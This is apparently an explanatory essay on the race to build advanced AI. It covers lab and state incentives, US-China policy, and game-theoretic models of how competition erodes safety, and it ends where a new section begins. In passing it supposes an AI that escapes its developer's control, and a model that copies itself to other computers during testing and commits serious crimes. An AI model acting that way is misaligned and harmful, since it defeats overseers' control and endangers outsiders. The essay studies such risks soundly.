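Commercial competition did not start the race to build general AI. DeepMind began as a scientific project, and OpenAI began largely as a response to DeepMind and Google. OpenAI then turned towards business to pay for computing. By December 2018, Musk was telling its leaders they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donations had brought in far less, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars that year because it feared Google.

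Since ChatGPT, each lab has had customers to lose, investors to satisfy and computing contracts to pay for. These would keep the labs moving even if their founders stopped distrusting one another. Amodei called for a slowdown in September (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*), but by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would not do most of it unless the rest of the industry did too. Amodei joined the race for the sake of safety, and he now wants to slow it and says he needs his rivals' cooperation to do so. That would be hard to explain if the technology or scientific ambition alone set the pace.

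## Why do governments race, and how does that affect companies?

An agreement among American labs to slow down would leave out their Chinese competitors, and the US government might not welcome it. Governments have their own reasons to want the lead in AI. A country can gain a great deal from a technology that earns its developer very little.

### What states hope to gain

The highest-stakes reason governments race is military advantage. Some strategists worry that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defences good enough to stop a counterattack (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The rival could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political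 scientist James Fearon doubts that this will happen. He argues that nobody could test such an attack in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep them off computer networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government might attack merely because it believed its rival was about to gain this ability.

Governments also want growth, which brings tax revenue. Suppose AI raised the growth of a $30 trillion economy from 2% to 3% a year. After ten years, the economy would be about $3.7 trillion larger than at 2% growth, and a government that collected 17% of it in tax would have about $640 billion more to spend each year.

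A government that controls a supply chain can use it to pressure others. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and motors. When it restricted exports in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work. The United States has used advanced chips in a similar way.

Governments care about their standing too. The Soviet Union's first satellite, Sputnik, had little direct military use in 1957, but it embarrassed the United States into a much larger space programme. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

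Being first matters much more for some of these goals than for others. Prestige goes mainly to the winner, and a military lead could be decisive if Fearon is wrong. But a country can get most of the economic growth that a technology brings even if somebody else invented it.

### Does inventing first make a country powerful?

The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson argued in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) that national power comes from dominating the most important new industry of the time. In their account, the country where the industry begins earns large profits before others can copy it, and uses the money to pay for its armed forces.

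Britain's cotton industry is the usual example. British inventors mechanised spinning in the late 18th century, and by about 1830 cotton goods made up roughly half of the country's exports. Britain also had the world's strongest navy. If AI follows the same pattern, a government should do whatever it can to keep its own companies at the frontier.

Jeffrey Ding disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use (electricity is an example), make a country powerful when they spread through its whole economy. That takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. He attributes even Britain's early lead more to the spread of iron machinery than to cotton.

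Ding's strongest example is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States became the leading economy. It did so even though Germany dominated chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry, and made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and British engineers had pioneered many of the machine tools used to cut metal precisely. American manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. But the United States also had a much larger population than Britain or Germany and far more land and raw materials, so its rise isn't a clean test of either theory.

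The disagreement matters for a race because a short lead in getting a technology is worth little if a rival spreads its use much faster. Suppose one country gets a technology first but takes 30 years to use it everywhere, while another gets it four months later and takes 20 years. If use grows steadily in both, then ten years after the first country starts, it has reached 33% of its possible use and the second has reached 48%.

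AI could differ from machine tools in two ways. A very capable AI could help businesses adopt it, which would shorten the decades of adoption that Ding's argument relies on. Its inventor might also keep it from others, which nobody could do with electricity. For now, open-weight models make AI difficult to withhold.

### What the United States and China are doing

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan recommended faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and exports of American AI systems to allies. It also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks and paying for research into how models work. In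 line with Ding's argument, it named slow adoption by large organisations as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI.

The US government has been less consistent about holding China back. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. On a million chips at $30,000 each, the government would receive $7.5 billion. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of these controls as a sign that the government hasn't always behaved as if it were in a race.

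Other American officials continued to treat AI as a contest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that it was "of utmost importance" for the country to keep its lead over China (Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026)). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

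China's main AI programme focuses on using the technology. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan also calls for better models, but its main numerical targets are for take-up of new AI devices and software agents, which it aims to raise above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

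Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China's government is also racing to build the most advanced AI systems. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China's chip policy supports this view. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have. A government racing to build the best model would want every good chip it could get, so Beijing seems to have put self-sufficiency ahead of speed.

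Some evidence suggests that China's government is racing. In 2017 it set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In early 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The fund is only one source of state money, but it equals about 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Some Chinese companies are clearly racing for AGI, but the evidence that their government is doing so is much weaker.

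### A model of two countries racing

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper by RAND researchers, models a race to AGI between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. Exactly one country then develops AGI. It gains A, and the other gains B from using its rival's AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

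If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. This cost is a shared hazard, a risk that one developer creates and that falls on everyone, such as an AI that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon. When its rival is going at the normal pace, a country gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the winner-loser gap. Suppose the first country gets 100, the second gets 40, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first. The left side is then 0.25 × 60, or 15. The table gives the expected results for a hazard below 15 and one above it:

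| Choices | Hazard costs 10 | Hazard costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go at the normal pace | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 75 for it, 45 for the other | 65 for it, 35 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 50 each |

When the harm from the hazard is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 60, although they could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each act in their own interest and both end up worse off.

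When the harm from the hazard is 20, a country whose rival is careful does better by being careful too, with a payoff of 70 rather than 65. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, for a payoff of 50 rather than 35. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to check on each other before restraint could last.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that exactly one country develops AGI. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones, so both countries might well develop it. If coming second were worth 80 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating would be 0.25 × 20, or 5, and even a hazard of 10 would make mutual restraint stable. The assumption is more reasonable if the first country could use its AI to hold the other back permanently, through self-improvement or by force. The researchers acknowledge that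 a latecomer might even do better by learning from the first country's work.

Restraint also looks unusually pointless in the model once a rival has accelerated, because the hazard is as large with one reckless country as with two. Suppose instead that the hazard lowers each country's payoff by 20 if one accelerates and by 40 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 35 by staying careful and 30 by accelerating too, so it would be better off being careful whatever the rival did.

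The assumption that both governments agree about the size of the hazard has the opposite effect. One optimistic government is enough to start the race if they disagree. For example, if one put the harm at 10 and the other at 20, the first would accelerate whatever the other did, and the second would expect this and accelerate too.

A second version of the model adds time. AGI may arrive in any year, and until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose each country chooses one pace for the whole race, the second country again gets 40, and the hazard causes a loss of 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the normal pace must earn about 0.6 a year more than racing to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 5 a year more. Restraint is harder to sustain when leaders think AGI is close. It may be hard to sustain even when they don't, because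 faster development might also earn more money before AGI arrives.

### Is the race partly talk?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Officials who believe a rival is rushing ahead have a reason to relax safety rules and stop sharing research. When the rival sees this, it has a reason to rush too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for researchers.

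Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2026 essay, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and can profit from policies that favour them.

Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States would soon have. Kennedy still ordered a large build-up, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

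Those who favour racing reply that the technology offers so much power that governments would compete for it even if nobody talked about a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what superintelligence could do. On this view, China's calm in 2026 is no reason to relax. Aschenbrenner added that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

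Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. China might attack before the United States got that far, and American leaders might not use their lead to improve safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator. They add that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

The effect of talking about a race is hard to separate from the effect of policies. Chinese commentators argue that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026), but their argument is about chip controls, which would have that effect however politicians described them. China's campaign to make its own chips also began years before the controls did. There is better evidence that American talk of a race has affected American policy, because politicians and companies openly cite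 it as a reason for decisions.

### How companies and governments push each other

In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect AI companies' right to train on copyrighted material. It argued that if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones couldn't, the race was "effectively over". It also asked for relief from state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, citing the race with foreign adversaries. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called in August 2026 for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

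Companies also cite China to support opposite policies. Anthropic has argued for strict chip controls to keep China from catching up. Nvidia, which sells chips there, has argued that the controls help China by creating a market for Huawei's chips. Each position fits the company's commercial interests, which is a reason to treat such arguments carefully, though either could be correct.

The US government depends on private labs because it has no frontier model of its own. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these are worth at most $800 million, about a thousandth of what the four biggest technology companies planned to spend in 2026, so military orders are too small to be driving that investment. A government can put much more pressure on a lab through regulations, export licences and the threat of a ban than through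 contracts.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the military's classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argue that its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

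The Pentagon could switch so quickly because OpenAI's models were about as good. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting its conditions and using much worse AI. In a close race, a lab that refuses a customer loses the business and may not prevent the use it objects to. Anthropic's app still went to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and its revenue grew enormously over the following months. The dispute may also have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for limits of its own, although it's unclear from the outcome how much those limits restrict the military in practice.

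The government doesn't always push for speed. In June it effectively banned Anthropic's newest models, which took some of the country's best AI off the market.

### Trump's answer to the slowdown calls, and the hotline

When Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that he warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. Several of the companies had used this argument themselves.

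Less than two weeks later, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council kept the usual term (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said that it must develop under human control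 (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and honest reports of accidents might bring their views of the danger closer together. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and it doesn't let either side check how carefully the other is building its models. The RAND researchers think lasting restraint requires that kind of checking.

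By 17 November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the next talks to cover pre-release safety checks on advanced models and human control over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither subject. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested the two countries might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could prevent even that.

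## In theory, does competition make developers take more risk?

The RAND researchers gave each country in their model only two speeds to choose from. Other models let developers choose how much safety to give up, and in most of them competitors take more risk than a single developer would. A third or fourth competitor makes things worse in some models but not in others.

### Giving up safety to win

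*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers never finish, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

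A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same as the winner-loser gap, except that it can come from distrust as well as money.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, these two effects balance at

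safety = M / (enmity × number of teams)

where M is the difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams, and safety can't exceed 1. If M is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose a safety level of 2/5, or 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. A team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with five teams it wins a fifth of the time instead of half. But cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

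The formulas give these chances of disaster when M is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams have no information about skill. When teams know each other's skill, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and having more teams makes a close rival more likely. AI labs are probably nearer to this second case because they can test each other's public models, although they keep some of their best work private.

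More teams can also make the race safer. When skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If M is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Is a third competitor worse than a second?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race ends with one winner. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that every firm releases a product. Each firm decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger, but the loosest restrictions at any firm determine the chance of a catastrophe for all of them.

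Suppose each firm values winning only a tenth as much as it fears a catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would take no risk, because it would win anyway. With rivals, the chance of catastrophe depends on how much a stronger product helps:

| Firms | A product 10% stronger than a single rival's wins 57% of the time | It wins 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |

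Two firms that fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win can therefore end up accepting a 42% chance of catastrophe. These are the safest outcomes that can last, but not the only ones. If every firm has already dropped all its restrictions, no firm can reduce the danger by being careful alone, so none has a reason to try.

In Polborn's model, the danger falls as firms join because a firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's puts itself at risk whether it wins or not. An extra rival doesn't reduce that risk, but it makes a slight advantage less likely to decide the contest. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's product can cause a catastrophe, so an extra rival reduces the risk a firm takes by being careless. The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on whether the losers' products can cause a catastrophe too. AI labs that come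 second still release their models, which is closer to Polborn's assumption.

In a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), Polborn reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. The model assumes that firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

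They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise gives the winner 120. With two equal firms, each expects 42 from its chance of winning and loses 30 on average from the catastrophe, for a total of 12. With three firms the total is −2, and with four it is −9. But if one of three firms drops out while the others continue, it still faces the average loss of 30 and can no longer win. It would rather expect −2 than −30, so it stays. (In the economists' model the danger also grows with the number of firms, which this example leaves out.)

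This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that apply to every firm reduce the pressure to keep up.

In the model, giving each firm more chips and other resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI safer when there are many firms and more dangerous when there are few. The economists also find that a firm can gain by committing to go slowly if its rivals believe it, because they then slow down too.

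### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. Suppose two developers could each release an AI that is worth V to whoever releases it first and nothing to the other. Releasing it costs 20. It has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each developer 500, an average loss of 100. A developer compares two options:

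Release first: 0.8V − 20 − 100

Let the rival release: −100

The loss of 100 is in both lines, so it cancels out. Releasing first is better whenever V is above 25, and that would still be true if the loss were 5,000. The next table compares this threshold with the values at which releasing the AI would be worthwhile for its developer and for the two developers together.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each developer | Better to release than let the rival do so | Developer expects to gain | The two together expect to gain |
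|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V above 25 | V above 25 | V above 25 |
| 500 | V above 25 | V above 150 | V above 275 |
| 1,000 | V above 25 | V above 275 | V above 525 |

In the second row, when V is between 25 and 150, each developer rushes to release an AI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The range is wider when the catastrophe is worse.

The result depends on the rival being certain to release an equally dangerous AI. Suppose instead that V is 100, the rival has a 60% chance of releasing if the developer waits, and both get 0 if neither releases. If a catastrophe costs 500, the developer gets −40 on average by releasing and −60 by waiting, so it releases. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the averages are −140 and −120, so it waits. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision when waiting might prevent it. This means Tan's model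 best fits the last moments of a close race, when each side believes the other is about to release.

The risk of catastrophe also stops cancelling out when a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, but in this case it gives the developer a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would cost it 500, going first instead of letting its rival do so reduces its expected loss by 50, which is more than the 20 it costs to release the AI. It would go first even if the AI earned nothing, and fearing a catastrophe more would make it more eager to hurry. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders both reasoned somewhat like this when they started labs to keep developers they trusted less from leading.

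Developers would hurry less if they shared the AI's value, V. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 500, suppose the second developer were guaranteed about 45% of V. Neither developer would then have a reason to go first until V reached 275, the point at which the two together expect to gain.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan tries to separate the danger of competing for a prize from the danger of sharing a hazard. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

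Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of ability, but it also means spending longer with dangerous models. A catastrophe at any of the three labs leaves them all with nothing. Otherwise each lab gets a payoff of 1, and one of them wins a further 3. A lab that finishes a year before another is 2.5 times as likely to win as that lab.

Gan compares this race with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their combined payoff. Gan also removes each cause of haste separately. Gan removes the contest by letting chance alone decide who wins the prize, and removes the effect of sharing the hazard by making each lab count all the danger its research creates, including the danger to the other two labs.

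| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Chance decides who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that finishes a month sooner gains 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from getting its money earlier and 2.5% from its better chance of winning. Its own research accounts for only a third of the total danger. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay at all three labs would raise the chance of survival by about 8.3% (three times 2.75%), or roughly from 25% to 27%. Under a common rule, no lab gets ahead of another and the labs consider all the danger together, so they accept a month's delay if it raises the chance of survival by 0.25%.

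Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The share that comes from removing the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the reduction. If the labs first have to count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which accounts for 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

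The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Neither cause alone makes the labs spend more than 3.1% of their computing on capability research.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe in the race instead of 75%. Removing the contest first accounts for 69% of the reduction, and removing it second accounts for 20%, an average of 44%. The contest contributes a smaller share of the danger when AI is less dangerous.

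These numbers depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore isn't evidence that competition makes labs race that fast. It shows only that if labs race that fast when the danger is that great, they can't be doing so only because they want their money sooner and ignore the danger to others.

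The reasoning fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is much lower than 75%. Below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their computing on capability research even without competition. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but they still suggest that 75% is extreme.

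The 69 months also look too long, because the labs in the model lose nothing when customers have to wait years for better AI, apart from a small monthly cost for getting their own money later. A shared rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. Gan's labs must also choose one research share for the whole period, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and speed up again in response to each other.

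### What would slow the race in Gan's model?

In Gan's model, narrowing the gap between winning and losing would slow the race a great deal and make it much safer. If the prize for winning made up a quarter of the labs' combined payoff instead of half, they would use 8% of their computing for capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Halving the advantage of finishing early would have almost the same effect. The sizes of these effects depend on Gan's assumptions.

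More labs make the race faster:

| Labs | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumes here that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share, so each lab in a larger group is responsible for less of it. If every new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may choose to go more slowly, as in Polborn's model. Total danger still rises with every extra lab up to five, because more labs are creating it.

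One lab can't do much alone. If it cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. This is less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, where rivals slow down after a firm commits to caution. If the prize is smaller, rivals in Gan's model can even respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

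If every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each lab's research would move all three forward together, so speed wouldn't help any of them win. Nor could a lab gain from speed while the others shared the danger. Open-weight releases fall well short of this, because developers publish the models after a delay and keep some of their methods private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

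Safer labs race faster, which offsets part of the benefit of safety research. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed, so Gan expects the agreement to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing the race.

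### When competition doesn't make products less safe

In all these models, cutting safety helps a developer win, but in many markets it makes a developer less competitive. If an AI model makes a mistake in 10% of jobs and each mistake costs the customer $200, mistakes cost $20 per job on average. A developer that spends $4 per job to halve the number of mistakes can charge up to $10 more. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, so competition makes the product safer.

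*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on this effect. When rival products are good substitutes, firms can even spend too much on safety to take each other's customers. But this requires that customers can judge how safe the products are. If they can't see the lower error rate in the example, they won't pay the extra $10 and the developer has wasted $4.

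Competition can still reduce spending on safety research that costs the same no matter how many customers benefit. Each competitor gains only on its own sales, as with the factory process that only a monopolist would pay to invent. It gains even less if rivals can copy the results.

Liability gives a developer another reason to be careful by making it pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies two firms that might have to pay for releasing an unsafe AI. Each firm can release its AI now, or test it for a period and release it later.

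Suppose the whole market earns $1 billion of profit a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that the technology has a dangerous flaw, which both firms' products would share, and the total liability for releasing it would be $5 billion. A year of testing would reveal the flaw for certain. Each firm's average profit then depends on how much of the second year's market a latecomer can win:

| | Latecomer wins 20% | Latecomer wins 40% |
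|---|---|---|
| Both test first | $400 million each | $400 million each |
| One releases now | $440 million for it, $160 million for the other | $280 million for it, $320 million for the other |
| Both release now | $300 million each | $300 million each |

When latecomers win only 20% of the market, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release an untested product and earn less than if both had waited. When latecomers win 40%, each firm does better by waiting, even if its rival releases now. The danger and the liability are the same in both cases, so only the advantage of being early causes the race.

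If testing is poor, a firm can also learn from its rival's mistakes. Suppose a year of tests would find the flaw only half the time. Two firms that both tested first would earn $25 million each on average, because they might still release a flawed product. With the latecomer's share at 40%, each firm would like the other to go first, so it could see whether the rival's product was safe before releasing its own. Choi and colleagues find that competition can even make firms release products too slowly in such cases.

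The right amount of liability depends on who benefits from the technology. Choi and colleagues show that if customers gain $3 for every $1 of the developer's profit, the developer should pay for only a quarter of the harm. A developer that had to pay more would hold back products that do more good than harm. Tan's figure is much higher, at twice the cost of the catastrophe to each developer, because the developers in Tan's model keep all the benefits and the payment has to offset the advantage of going first. Liability that is right for a single firm may still not stop two competitors from releasing their products too early.

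### Everyday faults and rare disasters

Customers can punish a developer only for failures they notice. If one model gets 5% of its answers wrong and another gets 2% wrong, a business that gives each model 1,000 jobs will see about 50 mistakes from the first and 20 from the second. But suppose a careless lab has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After three years, there is about a 97% chance that neither has caused one, in which case their records give customers no reason to pay more for the careful lab's models.

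The victims of a disaster may not be customers. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other computers during testing and commits serious crimes. The lab's customers might have been happy with its products. Market pressure should help more with large accidents that do hit customers, such as an AI programming tool introducing a fault into a company's main system.

Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company has. Suppose a lab with $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $10 billion, but the lab can lose only $100 billion, so its average loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion to remove the danger, even though that would save society an average of $10 billion. If it expects the government to rescue it or compensate its victims, it has even less reason to be careful.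 Trout also describes a model in which a company takes less care if it fears bankruptcy from poor profits more than from lawsuits. This could apply to a lab that thinks falling behind would ruin it.

Compulsory insurance could help because labs would pay for their risk every year instead of only after a disaster. If insurers can tell which labs are careful, they can charge those labs less. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the subject, thinks such insurance would be most useful for large accidents that harm outsiders. Tan suggests making developers deposit money before they release an AI, which they would lose if they released it without an independent safety certificate. As Tan accepts, no developer could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe, so both ideas work best for disasters that society would survive.

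Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake also works only if the first serious mistake doesn't kill everyone. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first year and prevent any further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a program that gives bad medical advice, but it may not hold for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

Tan predicts that even a smaller disaster wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take the whole prize. That seems too strong, because a serious accident could drive customers away from every lab or lead governments to impose liability, and either would change how much a developer earns by going first. But if the public blamed the whole industry, each lab would suffer only part of the damage from its own accident, so it would still have too little reason to prevent one.

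## Does racing lower quality and safety in other fields and in experiments?

Scientists do worse work on proteins that other teams are also studying, and car inspection stations pass more polluting cars when they have competitors. But American airlines kept getting safer after the government let them compete freely. So competition can reduce care, but it doesn't always.

### Scientists racing to publish

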